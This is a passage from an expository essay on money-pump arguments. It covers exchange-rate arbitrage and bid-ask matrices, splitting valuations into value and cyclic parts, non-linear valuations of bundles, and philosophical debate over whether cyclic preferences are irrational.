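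If a safe agent's terms violate the directed inequality, its round-trip losses may not form a pseudometric. For example, if the agent in the table would pay only $20 to swap the camera directly for the bicycle, the round-trip loss between them would be $65, more than the $10 + $20 that the triangle inequality allows. Replacing the $20 with the best path total of $55 reduces the loss to $30 and restores the inequality.

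An agent can also be money-pumped when her round-trip losses form a pseudometric. The stamp collector's losses satisfy the axioms because they are all zero, but the dealer can still pump her.

### Exchange rates with a spread

The theorem carries over to currencies once we take logarithms of the exchange rates. Almuzaini, Ararat and Ma (2025), in *Superhedging under Proportional Transaction Costs in Continuous Time*, trace the standard framework to Yuri Kabanov's work of 1999 and still build on it. In the version that Schachermayer published in 2004, π^{ij} is the number of units of currency i that buys one unit of currency j. A table of these numbers is a bid-ask matrix if, for all i, j and k:

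- π^{ij} is positive and finite,
- π^{ii} = 1,
- π^{ij} ≤ π^{ik}π^{kj}.

The last condition is Schachermayer's assumption that no chain of exchanges beats a direct one. Taking logarithms gives ln π^{ii} = 0 and

ln π^{ij} ≤ ln π^{ik} + ln π^{kj}.

This is the directed triangle inequality, with ln π^{ij} as the cost −w(i→j).

Rokhlin, in *Constructive no-arbitrage criterion under transaction costs*, explains how to read prices from such a table. Someone who sells one unit of j receives 1/π^{ji} units of i. The bid, or selling price, of j is therefore 1/π^{ji}, and the ask, or buying price, is π^{ij}. The theorem supplies a value function v for these terms. If we set S_i = e^(−v(i)), the inequality for v becomes S_j/S_i ≤ π^{ij}, and applying it in both directions gives

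1/π^{ji} ≤ S_j/S_i ≤ π^{ij}.

Numbers with this property are consistent prices. Each currency has one price, and the ratio of any two currencies' prices lies between the bid and the ask for that pair.

When the bid equals the ask, the rates alone must fix the ratios. *Arbitrage-free exchange rate ensembles over a general trade network* (2014) studies which rates determine all the others when only some pairs trade directly. With seven currencies, any six rates that link them all determine the other 15. Jiang and colleagues checked a table of seven currencies from November 6, 2007. A US dollar bought 0.6869 euros or 0.9187 Canadian dollars, so a euro should have bought about 1.3375 Canadian dollars, and the table gave 1.3374. No cycle of three currencies made a profit beyond rounding. Because every pair could be exchanged directly, longer cycles couldn't either.

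The crowns, florins and ducats from the discussion of Cournot's condition, where a trader could turn 1 crown into 1.2, show what a spread does. Suppose that dealers add 10% to every price:

| To buy | Paying in | No spread | With 10% added | Cheapest route with 10% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 florin | crowns | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 ducat | florins | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| 1 crown | ducats | 5.000 | 5.500 | 5.500 |
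| 1 crown | florins | 2.000 | 2.200 | 2.017 |
| 1 florin | ducats | 3.000 | 3.300 | 3.025 |
| 1 ducat | crowns | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.202 |

With 10% added at each of the three exchanges, a trader who goes from crowns to florins to ducats and back to crowns pays about 1.11 crowns for each crown received, so the cycle is no longer profitable. Going in the reverse direction costs about 1.60 crowns for each crown received.

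The prices with 10% added still don't form a bid-ask matrix because, for example, a ducat costs 0.22 crowns directly but only 0.202 crowns through florins. The last column fixes this by using the cheapest route for every pair. Consistent prices now exist, such as 1 crown for the crown, 0.53 for the florin and 0.19 for the ducat. The florin's price lies between its bid of 0.496 crowns and its ask of 0.55, and the ducat's lies between 0.182 and 0.202. The ducat's price in florins, 0.19/0.53 or about 0.358, also lies between its bid of 0.331 and its ask of 0.367. Any markup above about 6.3% would have been enough for consistent prices to exist, because 1.063 cubed is about 1.2.

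*Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* models traders who close profitable cycles by adjusting the exchange rate for one pair of currencies at a time, with no spread. Because the reverse rate is always the reciprocal, it changes too, so closing one profitable cycle can open another.

Real middle rates, which are averages of the bid and the ask, can also be inconsistent. In *Graph-based Semi-Supervised & Active Learning for Edge Flows* (2019), Jia, Schaub and colleagues looked at the 25 most traded currencies at one moment in October 2018. At the middle rates, a trader could have gone from Canadian dollars to euros to yen and back and turned one dollar into about 1.00015. A cost of 0.01% on each exchange would have turned this profit into a loss. Jia and colleagues then looked for rates between the bids and asks that avoid such cycles. Their solution moved the price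 of a Canadian dollar from 0.671200 to 0.671169 euros and made similarly small changes to the other two rates.

In a market that lasts more than one day, consistent prices must stay within the spread at every date, and the expected future price must equal the current one. Kühn and Molitor (2018), in *Prospective strict no-arbitrage and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing*, report that if there are finitely many possible futures, such prices exist exactly when there is no arbitrage. If there are infinitely many, a market can have no arbitrage and still lack consistent prices, even with only three assets. Traders in such a market may be able to come as close as they like to a sure profit without ever reaching one. Schachermayer dealt with this by requiring that the market still have no arbitrage if the spreads were slightly smaller. Kühn and Molitor found a weaker condition that also allows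 consistent prices to lie at the edge of the spread.

Consistent prices may not predict how anyone trades. *On the Existence of Shadow Prices* (Benedetti, Campi and colleagues, 2012) constructs a market that has consistent prices but no set of fee-free prices at which an investor would do just as well with the same trades. This happens because the investor wants to sell assets they don't own. The paper also proves that such fee-free prices always exist if nobody can do that.

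Traders use the same mathematics to search for profitable cycles. *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (2021) treats cryptocurrencies as points in a network and gives each exchange a weight equal to minus the logarithm of its rate, so a cycle with a negative total weight is an arbitrage. *Computing Minimum Weight Cycles to Leverage Mispricings in Cryptocurrency Market Networks* (2018) includes a fee in every rate, so trading back and forth between two currencies is never profitable and the search has to cover longer cycles. In *Jack The Rippler* (2021), a bot runs a version of Bellman–Ford on the best offers of a live exchange and has about 3.5 seconds to complete each round of trades.

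Programs can search for profitable cycles far more often than they find them. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, studied networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain at low cost. In the first quarter of 2025, programs built for cyclic arbitrage used more than half of all computation on two of these networks, Base and Optimism. Most of their transactions only checked prices. Of those that contacted an exchange, 6.3% on Base and 12% on Optimism made a trade. Profitable cycles therefore seem to be scarce there, although some attempts may have failed only because another program traded first. *If It Walks Like an Arbitrage* (2026) counts any round trip that ends with more of the starting asset as an arbitrage, before subtracting the cost of carrying it out, so a trader can complete an arbitrage in this sense and still lose money.

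### Separating values from cycles

The theorem gives a yes-or-no answer, but an observer may also want to know how much of an agent's behavior a value function can explain. Terms without a gap can be split into two parts. One is the closest consistent set of terms, which comes from a value function and which Jiang and colleagues use to measure inconsistency. The other is the remainder, which flows around cycles.

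Suppose an agent would pay $50 to swap a camera for a guitar and $30 to swap the guitar for a bicycle, but would need only $20 to swap the bicycle back for the camera. The sum round the cycle is $60, so the circulating part is an equal share of $20 on each swap:

| Swap | Exchange term | Part from values | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to guitar | +50 | +30 | +20 |
| Guitar to bicycle | +30 | +10 | +20 |
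| Bicycle to camera | −20 | −40 | +20 |
| Total | +60 | 0 | +60 |

The guitar is worth $30 more than the camera, and the bicycle is worth $40 more than the camera. These values fit the agent's terms best in the sense that they minimize the sum of squared errors. When the agent has compared every pair, we can also find them by averaging. Each good's value is its average advantage over all the goods, counting zero for itself. The guitar is $50 ahead of the camera and $30 behind the bicycle, so its average is 20/3. The camera's average is −70/3, which makes the difference $30, as in the table.

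The squares of the terms sum to 2,600 for the part from values and 1,200 for the circulation, which together equal the 3,800 for the original terms. Circulation is therefore about 32% of the total. All of a trader's profit comes from the circulation, because the part from values adds up to zero around any cycle.

We can extend the split to agents with a gap. Half the difference between w(x→y) and w(y→x) changes sign when we reverse the swap, so it divides into values and circulation as before. What remains is half the round-trip loss:

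w(x→y) = value part + circulating part − ½ℓ(x,y).

An agent is safe from money pumps exactly when, on every cycle, the circulating parts add up to no more than half the sum of the round-trip losses. If the agent in the table demanded an extra $20 on every swap, each round-trip loss would be $40. Half the sum of the losses around the cycle would then be $60, just enough to cancel the circulating parts.

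This also explains the four-good example. The circulating part is 5.5 on each step of the ring, or 22 in total. The round-trip loss on each step is 9, so half the losses come to 18, which leaves the trader $4. On the cycle a→b→c→a, the circulation is 11 and half the losses come to 19. The inconsistency is already present among three goods, but friction prevents a trader who uses only three from profiting from it.

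When the agent has not compared every pair, some circulation may not appear in any triangle. For example, if four goods are arranged in a ring and the agent has compared each one only with its neighbors, there are no triangles. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the circulating part into a local component, which shows up in triangles, and a "harmonic" component, which shows up only in longer cycles. In their six-item example, every triangle adds up to zero but the cycle through all six items does not.

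The local component can show which comparisons to distrust. Jiang and colleagues used Netflix customers' ratings to rank six films, then compared the circulation in each triangle with the differences in the final ranking. The circulation was larger than the difference in only two cases, both involving the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*. The order of these two films also depended on how the ratings were combined.

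Real comparisons are noisy, so a small circulating part may be due to chance. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, therefore built a statistical model around the same split. It assumes that most circulation is close to zero unless there is strong evidence otherwise. It gives a range of uncertainty for each part and a probability that the items have any consistent ranking. They applied it to two datasets on dominance among animals, where A may usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. They warn that a model which allows only a ranking will miss such cycles and also distort the ranking, because it can only represent the cycles as differences in strength.

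## Bundles, quantities and non-linear valuations

An agent swaps the guitar, camera and bicycle whole, but many goods come in quantities that people can split or combine before trading. A farmer can sell half a ton of corn and keep the rest, and someone with two mugs can sell one or both. Splitting and combining goods gives traders more ways to construct an exchange cycle, so an agent has to value quantities consistently as well as individual goods.

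### Why market prices are not ordinary distances

Cockshott and Cottrell (1994) also treated value as a metric in *Value's Law, Value's Metric*, three decades before Jalas. They study market value rather than one agent's valuations. Each point in their space is a bundle, and its coordinates are the quantities in it, such as 2 units of iron and 1 of corn. They suppose bundles that exchange for one another all lie at the same distance from the empty bundle, and ask which metric fits.

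Ordinary Euclidean distance puts a bundle of x iron and y corn at √(x² + y²) from the empty bundle, so bundles of equal value form a circle. If 1 unit of iron trades for 1 unit of corn, the same circle contains the bundle with 1/√2 (about 0.71) of each. Cockshott and Cottrell show that a trader who starts with 1 unit of corn could then do the following:

1. Swap the corn for 1/√2 iron plus 1/√2 corn.
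2. Sell the 1/√2 iron for 1/√2 corn.
3. Combine the two lots of corn, which come to 2/√2 = √2, or about 1.41 units.

A second round would give the trader 2 units and a third 2.83. Euclidean distance satisfies all four metric axioms, including the triangle inequality, so again the axioms do not rule out a profitable cycle.

The second step leaves the circle, because it exchanges the iron without regard to the corn. If nobody could break up a bundle, this step would be impossible and Euclidean prices would be consistent. But real goods are separable, and Cockshott and Cottrell conclude that this leaves only one kind of metric. Suppose iron trades at α per unit and corn at β, in any quantity. A bundle of x iron and y corn must then trade for αx + βy. If it were cheaper, a trader could buy it and sell the parts, and if it were dearer, the trader could buy the parts and sell the bundle. The distance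 between two bundles is therefore

d = |α·Δx + β·Δy|,

where Δx and Δy are the differences in the quantities of iron and corn. This also matches what Cockshott and Cottrell observe in markets, where bundles of equal price lie on straight lines. They go on to claim that exchange conserves the labor needed to produce goods, which, as they acknowledge, the geometry does not establish.

### Bundles of equal price

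Cockshott and Cottrell list positivity among the axioms of a metric, but their formula violates it. If the price of iron is α = 1 and the price of corn is β = 2, two units of iron cost the same as one unit of corn. The distance between these two distinct bundles is therefore |1 × 2 − 2 × 1| = 0. The formula gives a pseudometric, and grouping bundles of equal price leaves one point for each price, all on a single line.

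Manhattan distance, α|Δx| + β|Δy|, keeps positivity and still gets the prices right. It adds up the differences in each good without letting them cancel. It puts a bundle of 2 iron and 1 corn at 4 from the empty bundle, which is the correct price. Cockshott and Cottrell note that real price lines continue into debt, where this distance fails. Having 4 iron and owing 1 corn is worth 4 − 2 = 2, but is at a Manhattan distance of 6 from having nothing. Without debt, the distance gives every bundle the right price but can still give the wrong difference in value between two bundles. It puts 2 iron at a distance of 4 from 1 corn, even though they trade evenly.

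Cockshott and Cottrell's own formula also has trouble with debt, because it puts owning 2 iron and 1 corn and owing them at the same distance, 4, from having nothing. They point out that nobody would readily exchange a credit of one dollar for a debt of one dollar. A signed value difference would distinguish owning the bundle (+4) from owing it (−4).

Cockshott (2009), in *Hilbert Space Models Commodity Exchanges*, goes too far in concluding from a similar argument that the space of commodities is not a vector space, or linear space. Cockshott (2004), in *Re: Seminar*, had already reproduced an objection from Ian Wright that a space can be non-Euclidean and still be a vector space. Bundles can be added together and multiplied by numbers, at least if debts count as negative quantities. Market value in this model is also linear, so doubling the bundle of 2 iron and 1 corn doubles its price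 from 4 to 8.

### The value of a second mug

Jalas's second postulate is that personal valuations are usually not linear. One reason Jalas gives is that someone who needs just one of something is typically unwilling to pay more for further copies. Economists have relied on this idea since the nineteenth century, but Horowitz, List and McConnell (2004), in *Diminishing Marginal Value*, found that little direct evidence supported it. They gave people one, three or four mugs and asked how much money each person would want in exchange for giving one up. The average was $5.03 for people with one mug, $4.40 for those with three and $3.60 for those with four. Only the difference between one mug and four was statistically reliable.

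They found a larger effect at a sports-card show, where they gave visitors either one or three ticket stubs from a famous baseball game and offered to swap one for a stub from a football game. Of the visitors given one stub, 22.5% agreed, compared with 77.5% of those given three.

Suppose an agent values n mugs at 10√n dollars. To the nearest 10 cents, its values are:

| Mugs owned | Total value | Value added by the last mug |
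|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | – |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $14.10 | $4.10 |
| 3 | $17.30 | $3.20 |
| 4 | $20.00 | $2.70 |

This valuation is compatible with linear market prices. If every mug costs $4, the agent buys two and stops, because a third would add only $3.20. The table shows what another mug is worth to someone who already has some, which can differ from its price.

The example is a problem for Jalas's framework, in which valuations belong to goods. Two mugs with the same properties are at distance zero by the identity axiom, so the second cannot be worth less than the first. The simplest solution is to use total holdings instead of goods as the points of the metric space. No mugs and one mug are then $10 apart, one mug and two mugs are $4.10 apart, and no mugs and two mugs are $14.10 apart. The first two distances sum to the third, so the holdings lie on a line even though their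 values do not rise in proportion to the number of mugs.

### 100 packs of 2 and 2 packs of 100

Jalas's main argument against linearity is about packaging. In a linear space, multiplying a valuation v by β and then by α must give the same result as multiplying it by αβ, so α(βv) = (αβ)v. Jalas claims that this fails in practice because 100 packs of 2 products usually cost much more than 2 packs of 100, since they need more packaging, shipping and inspection.

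But putting mugs into packs is not the same as multiplying a valuation by a number. Jalas defines a good by its properties, and packaging is a property, so the two orders are arguably different goods. Suppose a seller charges $5 per mug and $1 per pack. The mugs cost $1,000 in either order, so the total is $1,100 for the 100 small packs and $1,002 for the 2 large ones. The price is 5 × mugs + 1 × packs, which is linear once packs count as a second good and has the same form as Cockshott and Cottrell's formula.

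The example can also fail to detect a non-linear valuation. An agent who ignored packaging and valued n mugs at 10√n would value both orders at 10√200, or about $141, since each contains 200 mugs. A better test is whether twice as many mugs are worth twice as much, which is false for this agent. Jalas's conclusion is right for many goods, but the falling value of extra copies supports it better than the packaging does.

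Some evidence suggests that people treat packaging as part of the good. Chicago Booth's *Seller Beware* describes experiments in which Shaddy and Fishbach asked people to sell one chocolate truffle. People who had a packaged set of four wanted more for the truffle than people who had a loose assortment. People offered 28 cents to add a truffle to a packaged group of three, and 42 cents to add one to a loose group. *Multiple-Unit Holdings Yield Attenuated Endowment Effects* reports that the usual reluctance to part with a possession is weaker in people holding several chocolates, but as strong as usual in people holding one chocolate or one box. This suggests that owners count a box as a single unit.

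### Valuing each trade separately

Non-linearity alone does not create a money pump. If value depends only on the total holding, the changes in value around any cycle sum to zero, whatever the shape of the value function. An agent that buys two mugs at the values in the table pays $10 for the first and $4.10 for the second. If it then sells the pair for $14.10, it breaks even.

Now suppose the agent prices each mug as if it were its first. It pays $10 for each, or $20 for a pair worth $14.10. If it then sells the pair in a single trade for $14.10, it has no mugs and has lost $5.90. The exchange terms round this cycle are +10, +10 and −14.10. Because their sum is positive, no value function is consistent with all three. The agent's mistake is to price the second mug without accounting for the one it already owns.

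Goods that are worth more together cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent values a pair of shoes at $50 and a single shoe at $1. A trader can sell the agent the pair for $50 and then buy back the shoes one at a time. If the agent prices each shoe as if it owned no other, it receives $2 and loses $48.

The corn–iron cycle works in the same way. For a person who values holdings by the Euclidean formula, swapping 1 corn for 0.71 of each good leaves the value at 1, but then swapping the iron for an equal amount of corn raises it to 1.41. This person would regard the second swap as a gain of 0.41 rather than an even trade, and would lose the same 0.41 by returning to 1 corn. The values are consistent, and a profit appears only if someone prices the iron as though it were the whole holding. Markets do price iron this way, because its price does not depend on how much corn the seller has.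 Separability therefore makes market prices linear but does not require personal valuations to be.

The answers in the mug experiment suggest that real owners may make this mistake. People with four mugs asked on average for $3.60 to give up one, $6.77 for two and $10.09 for three. These sums are nearly proportional to the number of mugs given up, but people who owned fewer mugs wanted more for each. People with three mugs, for instance, asked for $8.92 to give up two. If one agent had all these prices and would pay the same amounts to reverse each trade, a trader could buy three of its four mugs for $10.09, then sell two back for $8.92 and the third for $3.60, making $2.43. But these prices are averages from different people, with considerable sampling error, and the usual gap between buying and selling prices could easily remove the profit.

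Economists use the term narrow bracketing for making each choice as if it were the only one. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, tested for it by paying online workers to decode sequences of letters. Some workers had to decode 15 sequences and could do 15 more for extra pay. Others chose between decoding 15 in total and decoding 30 in total for extra pay, which is the same choice. In one version, the first group would do the additional work for $2.07 on average, while the second wanted $2.88. A third group, with no required work, wanted $2.31 for 15 sequences. The first group therefore asked for no more than people with no other sequences to decode, much like the agent who prices a second mug as its first. Workers only had to add 15 and 15 to see the total, so difficult arithmetic is unlikely to explain the result.

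A failure to combine choices can also cost people money directly. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, describe a hypothetical problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave to subjects, who made two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most subjects (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When subjects saw the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves, for a broad class of models, that an agent who always avoids such inferior combinations cannot treat its choices separately in any way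 that matters.

Ellis and Freeman ran three experiments, on investing, sharing money and shopping for fictitious goods. They found that 40% to 43% of subjects chose consistently with narrow bracketing, which means making each decision separately, and 0% to 15% chose consistently with considering all their decisions together. The rest fitted neither pattern exactly, so pricing trades separately seems common but not universal.

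Pricing each item as if it were the agent's first would be harmless if valuations were linear. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove that, given some continuity assumptions, separate and combined evaluation always lead to the same choices only if the value of two bundles together is the sum of their separate values. When goods come in continuous quantities, this means that value must be proportional to quantity. For example, an agent that values every mug at $10, however many it has, can price each of two mugs as its first and still break even on the pair.

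## The money-pump argument and the requirements it supports

The agent that pays full price for a second mug still ranks two mugs above one and one above none, so its ranking is consistent even though the amounts it pays are not. Philosophers usually direct money-pump arguments at rankings themselves. They conclude that certain preferences are irrational, even if nobody ever exploits the person who has them.

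### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson begins by retelling the story of Mr. S., who prefers the full professorship to the associate post, the associate post to the assistant post, and the assistant post to the full professorship. He starts with the contract for the full professorship. The dean hints that the assistant post, which has a higher salary, might be available, and Mr. S. pays him $20 for it. The dean then mentions that the associate post is more prestigious and the salary only a little lower, so Mr. S. pays another $20 to switch. He pays a third $20 to get the full professorship back. He is now $60 poorer with the same contract he started with, and the dean is ready to offer him the assistant post again.

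In the original 1955 paper by Davidson and colleagues, a department head charges Mr. S. $25 for each trade, and the story stops as the head proposes the third. They credited the example to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. The name "money pump" dates from 1965. Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept. Its explicit argument is that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the posts, because whichever one he took, he would prefer another.

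The modern argument has six steps:

1. Mr. S. has cyclic preferences.
2. If he prefers one post to another, he will give up at least some small amount to get it.
3. He accepts every trade that gives him something he prefers.
4. He therefore pays for a post that he could have kept for free.
5. It is irrational to do this knowingly.
6. If preferences force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational.

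The second step prevents Mr. S. from avoiding the money pump by never paying for anything. The third step is the weakest as stated, because someone who knew the dean's plan might refuse some of the trades.

### An agent who sees the trades coming

The dean knows which offers are coming, but Mr. S. does not. Losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality, so the argument has to work when Mr. S. knows the whole plan in advance. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) first show that the dean's original plan fails when he does. For simplicity, they put a fee only on the last trade.

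Mr. S. can use backward induction, which means predicting his last choice first and then working back to the present. At the third offer, he would hold the associate post and pay $20 to trade it for the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with the full professorship and $20 less. He likes that less than the assistant post, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer then gives him the assistant post for good. He prefers that post to the full professorship, so he makes this one trade and pays nothing.

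Foresight protects Mr. S. from the pump only if he also predicts his own later choices. Suppose he looks over all the possible results, decides that the associate post is acceptable, and sets out to get it. After two trades he has it, but then he prefers the full professorship and pays for it. Knowing the dean's plan did not help him, because he had not considered whether he would stop at the associate post.

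### Paying at the start

Rabinowicz had already found a pump that works against backward induction, in which the dean repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses, up to three offers in all. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz replaced it with a simpler one, the Upfront Money Pump. Mr. S. again starts with the full professorship, and the dean announces three offers:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate post.
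3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant post.

The dean makes each offer only if Mr. S. has refused the one before, and accepting any of them ends the trading. If he refuses all three, he keeps the full professorship for free. The table works backward from the last offer.

| Offer | Result if he accepts | Result he expects if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Assistant | Full | Accept |
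| Second | Associate | Assistant | Accept |
| First | Full, minus $20 | Associate | Accept |

Mr. S. pays the dean $20 at the outset for what he already has. He does this because he expects that his own later choices would otherwise leave him an associate professor, which he likes less than being a full professor with $20 less.

The argument's advantage over the older pump lies in its assumptions about those choices. By backward induction, Mr. S. should accept the first offer, so refusing it would already be a mistake. Critics ask why someone who has just chosen irrationally should trust himself to choose rationally from then on.

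The argument does not need that trust in the Upfront Money Pump, because it never relies on what Mr. S. would do after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer is rational. Then he has made no mistake when he reaches the second offer, and he can still rely on himself to choose rationally. Suppose refusing the second offer is rational too. He would then take the assistant post at the third offer, but he could have had the associate post, which he prefers, so refusing the second offer was not rational. He would therefore take the associate post at the second offer. But he prefers the full professorship minus $20 to that, so refusing the first offer was not rational either, which contradicts the starting assumption.

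The same proof fails for the older pump, where accepting the first offer leads to further offers. The proof would then depend on a prediction of what Mr. S. does after accepting, and his later choices would be unpredictable if accepting were itself the mistake. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because no further offers follow once he accepts.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the scheme to circles of any length and losses of any size. If Mr. S. would always pay one more cent for a post he prefers, however much he has already paid, the dean can announce a very long list of offers, each costing a cent more than the one after it. Reasoning by backward induction, Mr. S. then pays more than $1,000,000 at the first offer.

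*A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) avoids backward induction. Suppose a customer prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla, and has one tub of each. She swaps a tub of vanilla for one of strawberry, a tub of strawberry for one of chocolate, and a tub of chocolate plus a small fee for one of vanilla. Each swap seems an improvement whatever she does about the other two, so she doesn't need to predict anything. She ends up with one tub of each and less money. However, this assumes that another tub is worth the same to her however many she already has, which is often false, as the mug experiments showed. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that one trade might also affect how rationally she handles the next.

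### Keeping to a plan and remembering past offers

Mr. S. could decide at the start to refuse every offer and then do so, which philosophers call resolute choice. He would keep the full professorship and all his money, but at the third offer he would have to turn down an assistant post that he prefers to the post he holds. Gustafsson examines several accounts of how Mr. S. might manage this.

Mr. S. might act against his preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference is supposed to reflect everything he cares about at that moment, including any value he sees in having a plan. Or Mr. S. might change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he no longer wants the assistant post. But then he has avoided the pump by giving up the circle, which is what the argument says he should do. Or adopting the plan might make him unable to depart from it. But people can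 usually break their plans, and a way to make the plan binding would be an extra option that the dean never offered him.

A defender of resolute choice can reply to the first point that the plan serves Mr. S. better than paying $20 does, so a rational person should be able to follow it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason for adopting the plan but no longer applies at the third offer, where Mr. S. can abandon the plan for a post he prefers. The two sides disagree about whether rationality belongs to whole plans or to each choice. Gustafsson's argument assumes the second view through the principle called Decision-Tree Separability, by which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.

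This principle allows agents to remember options they have lost, but not to treat the loss as a reason. Suppose Mr. S. is in the dean's original scheme and has reached the associate post. He remembers that he once had the full professorship for free, so he refuses to pay $20 to get it back. But the free professorship is gone whatever he does, so its loss is a sunk cost. Refusing to pay for that reason would be like refusing to buy an umbrella in a downpour because you have one at home.

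An agent who remembers past offers can still avoid losing money. Mr. S. could make it a rule never to accept anything worse than an offer he has already refused. In the Upfront Money Pump, after refusing the associate post, he would have to refuse the assistant post too and so keep the full professorship for free. The rule works, but again only by making him refuse something he prefers.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally define invulnerability to money pumps and prove that behavior can meet this definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. The behavior can even meet a further requirement that they call maximal opportunism. To derive an ordinary ranking from maximal opportunism, they have to add two more conditions. Gustafsson can accept that avoiding money pumps is not enough to make behavior consistent, since his argument also depends on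 principles about what makes each choice rational. But the result undermines the simpler claim that anyone with inconsistent preferences will lose money.

Arif Ahmed proposed another defense, self-regulation, in 2017. The agent avoids, where possible, any step that could lead to a result it would have rejected if it had compared all the results side by side. In that comparison, Mr. S. might accept any of the three posts but not the full professorship minus $20, so he refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof that refusing is irrational still applies to Mr. S. He also constructs a money pump from gambles in which both initial choices lead to something the agent would have rejected, so the rule cannot guide it. Ahmed responds to the first point that an agent who follows the rule still avoids exploitation, whether or not refusing is irrational by backward induction.

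### Describing the outcomes more finely

Mr. S. might object that "full professor, minus $20" leaves out something he cares about. He would accept paying $20 for the post, but would find it humiliating if he could have kept the post for free. If these are different outcomes, he can prefer the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post in general and still refuse the dean's first offer.

Some finer descriptions of options are clearly legitimate. Davidson and colleagues treat an option as a different alternative once someone's valuation of it has changed, so a person who changes their mind does not count as inconsistent. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying home when those are the only options. These preferences are circular only if "staying home" is a single outcome. Staying home is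 cowardly when done to avoid mountaineering but not when done to avoid Rome, so a reasonable person may value the two outcomes differently.

Without a limit, though, this method could be used to excuse any sequence of choices. Under Gustafsson's rule, two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Cowardice counts as a real difference under this rule, but the humiliation of being pumped does not, because Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about that humiliation for its own sake. Even at the dean's first offer, Mr. S. predicts that he will not keep the full professorship if he refuses, so he should treat the chance of keeping it for free as lost.

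This reply is less secure than the proof about backward induction. Many people care about not being taken advantage of and would give up a small gain to avoid it. Gustafsson acknowledges that the rule departs from purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what people may care about. Money pumps appealed partly because they seemed to show that some preferences are irrational without judging which concerns are reasonable. With the rule, the argument depends on such a judgment.

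### Whether a sure loss shows irrationality

Few people will ever meet a dean like this one. A person can also be open to a loss without having done anything irrational, as anyone who carries a wallet is open to theft. The fifth and sixth steps of the argument have to explain why being open to a loss through cyclic preferences is different.

Dougherty gives a version of the money pump without an exploiter. His ice cream seller is a kindly old man who wants people to get the ice cream they like and lets them decide how small a fee to pay. The customer still makes a series of trades that leaves her with less money and no better off in any other way. The seller does not seem to be at fault, so it is natural to look for the fault in her preferences.

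She still needs someone to offer the trades, and she may never meet such a person. Gustafsson answers that rationality should not depend on luck. If two people have the same preferences and only one meets the dean, it would be odd to call only that one irrational. A single possible situation, however unlikely, is therefore enough to show that the preferences are irrational. He does not claim that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones usually do harm. Someone who thinks rationality is whatever serves an agent well in the actual world has little reason to accept his principle. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deliberately left the question open in 2020, saying that it would need another paper.

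Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that the usual objections show how an agent can avoid exploitation without resolving whatever is irrational about its preferences. If Mr. S. escapes the dean by keeping to a plan, his preferences are still cyclic, so exploitation looks more like a symptom of the irrationality than the irrationality itself.

Some philosophers therefore drop the series of trades and have Mr. S. choose from all three contracts at once. Whichever he takes, he prefers another, much as Davidson and colleagues argued. Levy replies that similar objections apply to this version. For instance, preferring one contract to another when only those two are on offer may not settle what to choose from three. The version also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational will already deny that a rational agent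 must always choose an option to which they prefer no other.

Another objection is that money-pump arguments would make ordinary preferences count as irrational. Suppose a trader offers you $1, then $2 in its place, then $3, and so on forever. You can stop at any time and keep the money, but if you accept every offer, you must give it all back and pay a fee. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems bound to accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require accepting every offer. If it did, you would foresee that accepting the first offer leads to a loss, and you would refuse it. You still miss a sure gain wherever you stop, since the next offer would have paid more. He therefore treats paying for what you could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a gain.

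### An agent that cannot rank its options

Even if the argument succeeds against Mr. S., it shows only that rational preferences are acyclic. Transitivity also fails when someone prefers x to y and y to z but is indifferent between x and z, or cannot compare them. Nobody can pump these agents with the dean's offers, because each offer relies on a strict preference. Gustafsson deals with incomparable options first, by arguing that rational preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

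This requires only that an agent have some way to rank options when it considers them. The agent does not have to compare everything in advance, just as a calculator does not have to store the sum of every pair of numbers. Davidson and colleagues' axiom requires even less, because it covers only the set of alternatives under consideration.

Suppose an agent has an apple and cannot rank it against an orange, and that paying a cent or two for either does not change this. A trader swaps the apple for the orange and then offers the apple back for a cent. The agent does not prefer to refuse either trade, so it may end up with its apple and a cent less. But it may just as well keep the orange, and then the trader has merely exchanged one fruit for another. Gustafsson therefore looks for a scheme in which a rational agent *must* pay. It has four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

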